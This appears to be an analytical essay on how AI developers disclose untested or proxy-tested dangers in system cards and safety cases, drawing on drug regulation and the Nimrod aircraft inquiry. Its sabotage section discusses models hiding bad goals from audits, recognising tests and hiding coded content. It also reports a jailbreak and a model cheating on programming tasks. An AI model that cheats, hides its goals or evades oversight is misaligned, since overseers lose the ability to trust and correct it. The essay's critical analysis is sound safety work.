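OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate any "jump in score of 30%" over GPT-5.4 Thinking. It evidently meant percentage points, since it compares GPT-5.5's 1.35-point gain with the 30% limit. Pro's gain was 8.29 points, also far below the limit. In relative terms, however, Pro's score was 27% higher, close to the limit, while GPT-5.5's was only 4% higher. A reader who saw only the GPT-5.5 result would not have known that the choice between percentage points and relative gains mattered.

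These results did not change the safeguards, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and that finding also applies to Pro. The claim that Pro is below Critical still needs support.

There is a good case for OpenAI's approach. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can run it many times and have another model choose the best answer, so the ordinary model has to be safe even when people use it this way. Pro mostly makes that use more convenient.

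This argument works only if the tests of the ordinary model also used a lot of computing, and some did. To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack well-defended software using "high test-time-compute" setups. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model up to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt in its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. Neither test shows how much further a Pro version would get.

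OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a separate report on an updated version of Sol. OpenAI ran the capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. It ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest effort settings because, it says, most people use the model that way. Those safety results are therefore proxies for how the model behaves at higher settings.

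### A model less capable than one already cleared

Full tests of weak models can be wasteful. An uplift trial, for example, is unlikely to reveal anything if the model can barely answer basic questions about the subject. A company that ran uplift trials on every model would have less money and fewer experts left to test its most capable models.

A developer can often avoid running the full test by first using a quick screening test that is clearly easier than the dangerous task. If a model fails the easy test despite a serious effort to bring out its ability, it would almost certainly fail the hard one. If it passes, the developer needs either the full test or other strong evidence.

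Model size alone is a poor substitute for a screening test. In simulated attacks on computer networks, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario in two of 30 attempts without hints, while the larger gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios. Two successes could be luck, but the smaller model also did better with hints and was the first to solve one of the harder scenarios. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model typically stopped sooner. Smaller models can also reach the same threshold as the flagship. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family, including the two cheaper ones, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

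Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 relies heavily on comparisons with stronger models. It concludes that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model on general release. For specific dangers, it mostly compares Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says it may skip costly work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

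| Area | What Anthropic reported for Opus 5 | What it said it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Five automated tests, on several versions of the model | Expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help) and uplift trials |
| Chemical weapons | Monitoring and filters, but no test results | Dedicated red-teaming |
| Automated AI research | Benchmarks on an earlier version, staff experience and internal measures of research speed | Some internal measures, for competitive reasons |
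| Cyberattacks | Five benchmarks, plus simulated networks run by the UK AI Security Institute | Nothing stated |
| Misalignment | Behavioral audits, monitoring of use inside the company and outside testing | Nothing stated |

This is a much better record than a bare statement that Opus 5 resembles an earlier model, because readers can see what Anthropic skipped and why, and can check the comparison for each danger.

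The comparison is well supported in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, and the previous Opus model, Opus 4.8, produced two. But Opus 5 has slightly looser safeguards than Fable 5. Anthropic lets all users search for security holes in source code with Opus 5, partly to help programmers write safer software, and blocks this on Fable 5. Ordinary users may therefore get more help with this task from Opus 5, even though it is the weaker model.

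The evidence for biology is less convincing. Opus 5 reached the level Anthropic considers notable on four of the five automated tests, so these tests could not rule out that level of capability. It also did about as well as Mythos 5. On virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. It was slightly better at designing RNA sequences from scratch, but slightly worse on most measures when both models could learn from earlier attempts.

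Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 5 is weaker comes from watching it work on longer projects, where it tended to get stuck checking its own work. In one experiment the company describes in detail, each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, when it went silent for the last eight hours.

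Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale. With one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5, chance could easily explain the result. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. The final version of Opus 5 might also behave differently from the early one, and a user might be able to stop the endless checking with better instructions.

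The reasoning is also somewhat circular. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Opus 5 because it judged that the model was no stronger than Mythos 5, but those tests could not establish which was stronger. Expert red-teaming or an uplift trial might have done so. Anthropic may well be right about Opus 5, and it applies the protections it uses for models that might help people make known biological weapons. But its conclusion that Opus 5 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons rests partly on a comparison it has not tested thoroughly.

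### Small updates

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so many results come from a version that differs slightly from the released one. For o3-mini in January 2025, OpenAI said that it had run the red-teaming and two persuasion studies on a "near-final" version, and all other tests on the final one. It said that the final version had the same base model with small improvements from later training, and that it considered the earlier findings still valid. The word "improvements" hints that the earlier results may slightly understate the final model's abilities.

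OpenAI had been less clear about o1 a month earlier. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi complained that the report described a substantially weaker version of the model than the one OpenAI released, and that the company had not mentioned that the report was out of date.

The biosecurity organization SecureBio took a better approach with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, it tested two pre-release versions and planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model and report any differences. This approach allows a launch to go ahead using results from the earlier versions, with results from the released model replacing them later.

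Safeguards can also change in the last days before a launch. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final setup worked, so its result applies only to the old safeguards. OpenAI says the final setup blocked all the serious cybersecurity jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found, which is useful evidence but doesn't replace the missing check.

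A developer that calls an update small can test this by running the same questions on both versions, but it needs a lot of questions. If two versions each answer a separate set of 100 questions and score around 50%, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" would be the mistake Altman and Bland described.

### How drug regulators extend results

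Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the company that wants to reuse a result. To sell a generic version of a pill, for example, a company usually doesn't have to repeat the original trials. Instead, it gives volunteers both versions and compares the drug levels in their blood. In the US, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of those levels generally has to lie between 80% and 125%. A study with too few volunteers produces a wide interval and fails, so the company has no incentive to run a weak comparison.

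Even a change to an inactive ingredient can alter a drug's effects. In 1968, an Australian manufacturer replaced the filler in its capsules of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, with lactose. Patients absorbed more of the drug from the same dose, and many developed symptoms of an overdose.

AI developers could adopt the same kind of rule. Suppose a developer decides in advance that two versions count as equivalent if their true scores differ by less than five percentage points. If both score around 50% on separate sets of questions, each would need to answer more than 540 questions for the 90% confidence interval for the difference to fit inside that range, even if the two scores were identical. Using the same questions for both would usually reduce the number.

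Regulators have a related procedure for new groups of patients. E5, a 1998 guideline from the international body behind the FDA's guideline on control groups, covers using trials from one region to approve a drug in another. The company has to consider whether differences in genetics, diet or medical practice could change the drug's effects. If they probably would not, the regulator may accept the foreign trials. Otherwise it can ask for a bridging study, a smaller study in the new population to test whether the original results apply there. This might measure only a short-term effect, or be a controlled trial if there is more doubt.

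A comparison can also show that the results apply only with an adjustment. Researchers found that Asian patients had about twice as much of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin in their blood as white patients who took the same dose. The US label recommends a lower starting dose for Asian patients, so doctors can still rely on most of the original evidence.

Two pills that produce the same levels of a drug in the blood will usually have the same effects. AI developers have no measure as informative as a blood level. Two models with the same benchmark scores may perform very differently on a long project, as Anthropic believes Opus 5 and Mythos 5 do. A bridging test for a model should therefore resemble the dangerous task as closely as possible.

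### What a proxy claim should state

A developer that relies on a proxy result should give four facts for each danger. The example uses biological risk and GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Fact | What the developer should write | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | The exact version tested, the test conditions and the result | GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treats as High in biology |
| Differences | Any change in training, computing time, tools or safeguards | The same underlying model, with parallel computing |
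| Direction of expected error | Whether the released model is likely to be more or less dangerous than the result suggests | Probably more capable |
| Spot check | Any test run on both models, with both scores, or a statement that there was none | Biochemistry: 32.32% for GPT-5.5 and 39.26% for Pro |

The direction of error may differ between tests. Extra computing time usually makes a model more capable, but it could make the model either more or less likely to refuse a dangerous request. If the developer doesn't know the direction, it should say so.

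The best test to repeat is usually the one on which the source model came closest to a threshold. If the released model scores seven points higher than the source model on that test, a source model result 20 points below the threshold on a similar test is still useful evidence. If that result was only five points below, the developer needs to run the similar test on the released model too.

The source model should also have been tested directly. If a developer clears each new model by comparing it with the last one, small differences can add up. After five updates that each raise a score by four points, the newest model would score 20 points above the only one anyone tested.

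## Marking untested claims in a safety case

Once a developer has recorded a status for every danger, it still has to explain why the results together show that the model is safe enough to release. It does this in a safety case, which starts with an overall claim, such as "this model is safe enough for public use". Narrower claims support it, and each of those rests on still narrower claims or on evidence, such as a test result. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines this kind of argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim".

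A missing test can go unnoticed in a safety case when the argument relies on an unstated assumption. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon, and its evidence is a low score on a chemistry benchmark. The conclusion follows only if outsiders could not raise the score much, for example by training the model on chemistry papers. If the developer never tried to raise the score and doesn't say so, the reader sees a claim backed by evidence and has no reason to suspect a gap.

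A hazard can also go untested because nobody identified it. A safety case may claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a hazard log. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that the real argument is often less straightforward. The claim also covers only identified hazards, so it is easier to meet when the developer has searched less. A developer that thought of three hazards has far less to mitigate than one that thought of 30.

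### Notation for unfinished arguments

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the author split a goal into smaller ones, such as one for each danger. A circle points to a piece of evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes claim trees, which work in much the same way but use fewer symbols.

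An author draws a small diamond under a goal they have not yet supported, to mark it as "undeveloped". *Syntax in YAML*, the instructions for a program that draws GSN diagrams from text files, says an author can either give a goal support or mark it undeveloped, but not both. The program also checks that every goal has one or the other. It cannot check whether the support is any good or detect goals missing from the diagram.

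GSN also has a symbol for an assumption, an oval attached to the part of the argument that depends on it. In the chemistry example, the developer would write "outsiders cannot raise the score much with further training" in the oval. A reviewer could then dispute the assumption or ask for it to be tested.

The 2021 version of the standard added a way to record doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. A doubt may concern a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For instance, if a model passes a test for sabotage, a reviewer might add the doubt "the model may have recognized the test" and draw a line from it to the result. If the developer has a good answer, the doubt and the answer both stay in the diagram. Otherwise, the author marks the result as defeated, and it no longer supports the claims above it.

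### The Nimrod safety case

These marks do little good if the people who approve a system see only the top claim. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and caught fire on a hot-air pipe.

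The aircraft had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases from 2001, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third by 2005. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The groups overlap, so together they cover less than 70% of the hazards. The fire hazard from the hot pipe, H73, was in both.

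At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. The review found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open, many of them with only a vague recommendation for "further work". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team didn't read them carefully, and later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, rating H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave recalled in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

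Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This made the safety case a paperwork exercise, and some of its claims were false. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system as protection for the area where the fire later started, but that area had neither. It also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 operational aircraft were having about one such leak every two weeks. The false claim about fire suppression may have done more harm than leaving the entry blank, because it gave readers a reason to stop asking about fire.

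BAE Systems had labeled its unfinished hazards, so better labels alone would not have saved the aircraft. The people at the handover meeting also needed to see the labels. It would have helped to have a rule that the top claim is open if any claim it depends on is open, and that the number of these open claims goes on the first page. The people at the meeting would then have learned at the start that 40% of the hazards were open, including a potentially catastrophic fire.

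In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologized. In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs about plans for a new military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

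Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. The name doesn't seem to have caught on, since the authority's own manual still says "safety case", but the idea applies well to AI. Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that a safety case should argue "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is needed. He was wary of GSN because its top goal is usually that the system is safe, which can tempt authors to work backward from that conclusion. He had also seen GSN diagrams several yards long that nobody could easily check.

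### Inability arguments

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model cannot cause harm Y because it cannot do X. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an early template for applying this argument to hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could contribute to a serious cyberattack, then chooses test tasks to stand in for each one, decides how to run the tests, and links the results to the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

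Any link can have a gap that goes unnoticed. For example, the list may leave out a type of attack. The test tasks may also be harder than the real ones, in which case a model could fail the test and still help an attacker.

The following invented fragment shows how to mark such gaps.

- Top claim: The model cannot get an unskilled attacker into a company's network.
- Assumption: The attacker uses the public version of the model and has no expert help.
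- Strategy: Consider each known way into a network separately.
  - Claim 1: The model cannot break in through known software flaws. *Tested, negative.* It never succeeded in 300 runs, and a human expert completed the same tasks.
  - Claim 2: The model cannot steal passwords. *Inconclusive.* Of 200 runs, 80 crashed.
  - Claim 3: The model cannot trick employees into giving it access. *Undeveloped.* Nobody has tested this.

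The developer cannot make the top claim on this evidence. It can say that the model breaks in through known flaws in fewer than about 1% of attempts under the test conditions, and that the model's success rate through the other two routes is unknown. To make the top claim, the developer would have to repeat the second test and run the third. Otherwise, it can base the safety case on safeguards.

An attacker needs only one way in, so all three claims have to be true, and averaging their probabilities would be a mistake. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in the first claim and gives the other two a 50% chance each. The average is 65%, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 24%.

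The logic is different if the sub-claims describe steps in a single attack. If an attacker has to complete all three steps and the model cannot do the first, the attack fails however good the model is at the others. One sound negative result would then be enough, and the developer could leave the other two claims undeveloped. This argument also assumes that the attacker can't get another AI model or a hired hacker to do the missing step. The developer should therefore state in the strategy whether its sub-claims are alternative routes or required steps in a single attack.

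Developers are finding it harder to make inability arguments as models improve. In spring 2025, OpenAI could still argue that o3 was below its High threshold in cybersecurity. The same claim about Astra would now be false.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the company's conclusion that the model cannot replace an entry-level researcher, but called the argument "more tenuous than for any previous model". In one test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of software run 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work.

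The conclusion relied mainly on Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of them at first disagreed with the conclusion, with three calling such a replacement likely and two thinking it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up, and METR worries that the follow-up may have pressured them. A safety case should record the original answers as a reason for doubt about the survey, alongside Anthropic's reasons for setting them aside.

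METR believes that developers could still design tests that establish an upper limit on current models' capabilities. Anthropic has committed to writing a sabotage report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its safety framework would not depend on judgments about such limits.

### "No evidence" in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The company concludes that this risk is "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6. This conclusion does not cover harm that people deliberately cause with the model's help.

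Much of the argument is about whether the model has dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic made three claims about this, and METR gave a verdict on each.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce such goals | Agree |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
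| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |

The second claim is easy to accept because it concerns only what Anthropic found. It is evidence about the model only to the extent that the third claim is true. The third claim is itself an inability argument, and it has the same role as assay sensitivity in a drug trial. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the three claims is sufficient alone.

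To support the third claim, Anthropic cites positive controls, experiments in which researchers deliberately gave other models bad goals or habits and checked whether auditors could find them. An automated audit identified seven of ten planted quirks in one model. In another experiment, an automated audit rated all four models as less well aligned than ordinary versions. A person working with an automated auditor caught all three saboteur models.

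This is useful evidence, but all of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and the researchers worked hard to conceal the bad behavior in only one experiment. The samples are also small. Auditors who catch only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

METR mainly doubted the sensitivity of the assessment. It expected models to recognize many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and Apollo Research had declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally for a similar reason. Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both with and without an attempt to suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. METR still wanted a deeper analysis of how often the model recognizes tests and how this changes its behavior.

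METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. In one of its examples of clearly misaligned behavior, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on a set of long programming tasks, probably more than twice the rate of Opus 4.5. The comparison was not rigorous, and cheating on a task is very different from planning sabotage, but an assessment that missed minor misbehavior may also have missed something worse.

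Because Anthropic laid out its argument in parts, a reader can trace which conclusions this doubt affects. The company examined eight pathways to catastrophe and rated how much the model's apparent lack of bad motives reduced the risk in each. It rated the reduction "strong" for three: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning of later models' training data, and sabotage of government decisions. METR "mostly" agreed that the risk was low for those three and fully agreed for the other five.

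METR accepted the overall conclusion, but said its confidence came partly from the weeks Opus 4.6 had already been in public use without a major incident. The Nimrod's record also reassured people, but they used it as a reason not to look for hazards, while METR had examined the argument in detail. Even so, a few weeks without an incident would be weak evidence about a model that waits for a better opportunity. Anthropic considers such a model possible in principle but very unlikely at current levels of ability.

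Anthropic disclosed several gaps in its evidence, but readers have to find them in footnotes and in the middle of paragraphs. GSN marks would make them much easier to see.

| Sub-claim | What Anthropic reported | Suitable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks do not strongly encourage the model to seek power | An AI grader gave no task more than 18 out of 100 for this risk, but failed to run on "a small minority" | Supported for the graded tasks, with a separate claim for the rest |
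| The model cannot misbehave so rarely that tests miss it | One test, with too little elicitation for Anthropic to trust the result | Inconclusive |
| The model does not generally hide coded content in its output | An expectation based on related tests, "without direct evidence" | Undeveloped |

METR learned privately that the grader had failed on 4% of the tasks and that Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those tasks. It also learned that the model's score on the second test was low. Anthropic could probably have published both facts with little downside. Even though the low score proves nothing, it is worth publishing because a high score would have been alarming despite the weak elicitation.

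Anthropic's summer 2025 sabotage report stated that its case depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale in ways that might give Claude more opportunities for sabotage. METR noticed that the 2026 report omitted this assumption and asked Anthropic to restore it. The assumption had become more important because Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6.

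METR's verdicts come with qualifications. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it required only one change, to the wording of a minor issue. METR also removed two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its report in response to an earlier draft of the review. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the original February version of the report. That review has the same overall conclusion and main disagreement.

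### Whether a list of hazards can ever be complete

These marks apply only to dangers someone has thought of. The UK military standard *DEF STAN 00-56* requires that "all credible hazards and accidents are identified", but nobody can prove they have done this. The problem is worse for AI models, because they have far more uses than an aircraft and can acquire abilities their developers did not plan.

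The Nimrod's engineers had put the hot pipe on their list, but they missed the most likely way for fuel to reach it. Fuel could escape from a valve during midair refueling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in again near the pipe. The Military Aviation Authority notes that experience with the aircraft had already revealed this route.

A developer can't show that its list of dangers is complete, but it can describe how it searched for them, including who took part, which incident records and public lists they used, when they stopped, and which dangers they left out on purpose. A reader can then judge the search without knowing what it missed. In the Nimrod's case, such a description would have revealed that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped draw up the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that very few people there knew it existed.

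The developer can also roughly estimate how many dangers it has missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 dangers, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the dangers on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the dangers, which would make 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different dangers, so about five are still missing. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to miss the same dangers, as they may if both work for the developer.

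Developers can also argue about broad types of danger. Anthropic calls its eight pathways "sufficiently representative" because it expects nearly all the relevant risk to pass through one of them or through something similar that the same precautions would address. METR agreed with this reasoning. Anthropic also says it knows of no way to rule out bad behavior in situations it has not tested. In the rest of the report, it therefore assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare, undiscovered forms of misalignment and argues that the risk of catastrophe would still be very low.

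## Writing the statement, with a worked example

Even after a developer has chosen a status for each danger, unclear wording can lead readers to mistake "not assessed" for "assessed and found safe". US drug regulators have had to solve the same problem, because companies often sell drugs to groups that were barely represented in the trials.

### Wording that drug regulators prescribe

FDA's *Specific Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (1997) added a "Geriatric use" subsection to drug labels, so that doctors could easily find information about patients aged 65 and over. If nobody has noticed a difference between older and younger patients, the company uses one of two standard texts, depending on how many older people took part in its trials.

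If a drug company tested too few older people, it states that its trials "did not include sufficient numbers" of them to determine whether they respond differently from younger people. It then advises doctors to choose a dose cautiously, usually starting low, because older people more often have weak kidneys, livers or hearts and take other medicines.

If enough older people took part, the company gives the percentages of participants aged 65 and over and 75 and over. It then states that it observed no overall differences, but that greater sensitivity in some older people "cannot be ruled out".

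In both cases the company saw no difference, so the wording depends on whether its trials could have revealed one. *Prescription Drugs*, a review of the FDA's rules on older patients, likewise says that a company can better detect effects unique to older people when more of them take part in its trials.

Applied Clinical Trials, a trade journal, examined the labels of 82 new drugs that the FDA approved over three years. For 26 drugs, the trials had too few older people. For another 44, they had enough and found no significant difference. If companies could write only "no differences observed" in both cases, these 70 labels would look the same, and doctors could not tell that more than a third were based on too little data.

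A trial with enough people over 65 may still include very few over 85. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA advises companies not to treat older patients as a uniform group, and to report narrower age bands separately when they differ in important ways. An AI developer that has tested only one kind of cyberattack should likewise avoid making general statements about cyberattacks.

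Companies usually exclude pregnant women from trials, so they often have no human data on pregnancy when a drug goes on sale. A separate labeling rule that took effect in 2015 requires them to say so on the label and to report what animal studies found, or state that there are none. Doctors can then see whether a reassuring result comes from women or from animals. Companies must also give the usual rates of birth defects and miscarriage, because both can occur without any drug.

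The pregnancy rule allows a shorter statement only when a patient's body does not absorb the drug, as with some creams. The company then writes just that it does not expect the fetus to be exposed. The lack of absorption is a firm physical reason, like the lack of audio output that rules out voice cloning.

### What an AI statement should contain

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists what AI evaluators should report about a test: its purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

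This list assumes that a test took place. A statement that can also cover an untested danger needs at least the following fields.

| Field | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Danger | Readers take a biological result as evidence about chemical weapons |
| Status | Readers take silence for a clean result |
| Exact model version and settings | Readers apply the result to a different model with the same name |
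| Test | Two scores look comparable although the questions have changed |
| Number of trials | Zero cases in ten runs looks as good as zero in 10,000 |
| Result | Readers get a verdict such as "low risk" and cannot check it |
| Detection limit | Readers take "not seen" to mean "never happens" |
| Reason, if there was no test | Readers cannot tell a sound decision from an oversight |
| Who decided | Nobody has to answer for the decision |
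| What follows for release | Everyone knows about the gap and nobody acts on it |
| When the developer will look again | The reason for the gap goes out of date |

The statement needs to give an exact version because different models can share a name. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool, so those two names refer to four different models. Tests change too. A virology question set that OpenAI used had 350 questions in July and 322 by September.

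OpenAI's August update also shows why a statement needs a date or condition for reassessment. The company wrote that it "did not run" its virus-shell test on the updated models because the other two tests for its Critical biology threshold had already come out below their limits. Under its majority rule, the third result could not change the outcome. The statement, one of the clearest of its kind in any of OpenAI's reports, also says that the company's evaluation team made the decision.

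In September, however, OpenAI retired both of the other tests and kept the virus-shell test, so within a month its reason for skipping that test had largely disappeared. OpenAI could still cite the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored below the limit. But a condition such as "we will run this test if we retire either of the others" would have prompted its staff to go back and check.

If the test questions are too sensitive to publish, the developer can still tell the public how it created and checked them, as ISED suggests. It can nearly always name the danger publicly, along with its status and the reason for that status.

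### The example: GPT-6 Luna

On September 22, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its GPT-6 family, and added an appendix about it to the report on GPT-6 Astra. The appendix has scores for four biology tests related to the High threshold, which concerns helping novices create known threats. It has no column for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's argument about Luna depends on comparing the two models. The Sol scores in the last column below come from OpenAI's July report.

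| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 69.2% | Shown only in a chart |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 38.6% | 48.0% |

Rewritten with the statuses proposed earlier, the main entries for GPT-6 Luna look like this:

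| Danger or ability | What OpenAI published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with known biological threats | Four scores, two of them above the threshold | Inconclusive, treated as High |
| Helping experts create new biological threats | Tests "not required" | Assessed on another model only |
| Helping with chemical weapons | No separate result | Blank |
| Controlling its own visible reasoning | Omitted "in line with previous system cards" | Not assessed |
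| Exploiting newly disclosed security holes | No challenges completed | Inconclusive |
| Reverse engineering software | No result and no comment | Blank |

**Known biological threats.** GPT-6 Luna's virology score is far above the threshold. Its two-point lead on the unpublished procedures is well within the margin of error for a 156-question test. OpenAI calls these thresholds "indicative" because a model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be of little use to a novice doing that work. "Inconclusive" is therefore the more accurate status, with OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High recorded beside it.

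For new biological threats, OpenAI writes that separate Critical testing was "not required" because GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests. This gives a reason, but "we did not run these tests" would have been clearer, because OpenAI could still have run tests that were not required.

Readers can confirm the comparison on three of the four tests. The fourth, the hands-on knowledge test, is harder to judge because Astra's score depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals, and the company does not state which method it used for GPT-6 Luna. It says that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores against jailbreaks may reflect a tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. If GPT-6 Luna's 69.2% counts refusals as wrong, its true ability could be higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

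The High tests are also an imperfect guide to the Critical ones. GPT-6 Sol, the middle model in the new family, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on virology and on the unpublished procedures, but better on two of the four Critical tests. It scored 0.534 against 0.529 on virus shells and 0.463 against 0.43 on bat coronaviruses. The differences on these two Critical tests are tiny, and both models scored below the thresholds.

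OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, because even Astra stayed below all four Critical thresholds. This is a stronger argument than the one OpenAI gave.

**Chemical weapons.** OpenAI says it focuses on biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses those tests as indicators for chemical threats too. It treats GPT-6 Luna as High in both areas. OpenAI does not say whether it ran any chemical tests, so an outsider has to leave the chemical entry blank, though the company could fill it in with one sentence.

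Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, so they want to know whether the model can shape that reasoning on command. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to shape its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-6 Sol and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI left out GPT-6 Luna "in line with previous system cards". But in its July report, two months earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had run the tests "only on Sol and Terra" and gave no reason for leaving out GPT-5.6 Luna.

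OpenAI may have assumed that smaller models lack this ability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in the older family, did show little of it. But GPT-6 Sol has more of it than the older family's flagship, so the assumption needs rechecking.

GPT-6 Luna completed none of the challenges in a test based on security holes that became public between June and August 2026. Astra's success rate was 31.5%, so at least some of the challenges are possible. OpenAI does not give the number of challenges or attempts, so readers cannot calculate a detection limit. If Luna made 50 attempts, for instance, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, about the same as GPT-6 Sol's 5.5%.

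Readers could also wrongly conclude from the zero that the model cannot write exploits. On ExploitGym, a larger test with 869 older security holes, GPT-6 Luna produced working exploits for 11.6%, or about 100.

OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, which measures how well a model can work out what a program does without its source code, but the appendix has no SRE-Bench results for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also ran five tests of AI research ability on Astra, and the appendix has GPT-6 Luna results for only two of them. It concludes that GPT-6 Luna is below High in that area without mentioning the other three tests.

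### An unexplained dash

In another table, OpenAI compares how safely its models respond to cybersecurity requests. The entry for GPT-5.6 Luna on one group of simulated tasks is a dash, with no footnote. The dash could mean that OpenAI didn't run the test, that the run failed, or that the result wasn't comparable.

The dash matters because readers can't compare GPT-6 Luna with its predecessor on the simulated tasks. On ordinary chats in the same table, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 4.9% for GPT-6 Luna, so a reader would want to know whether it also rose on the simulated tasks.

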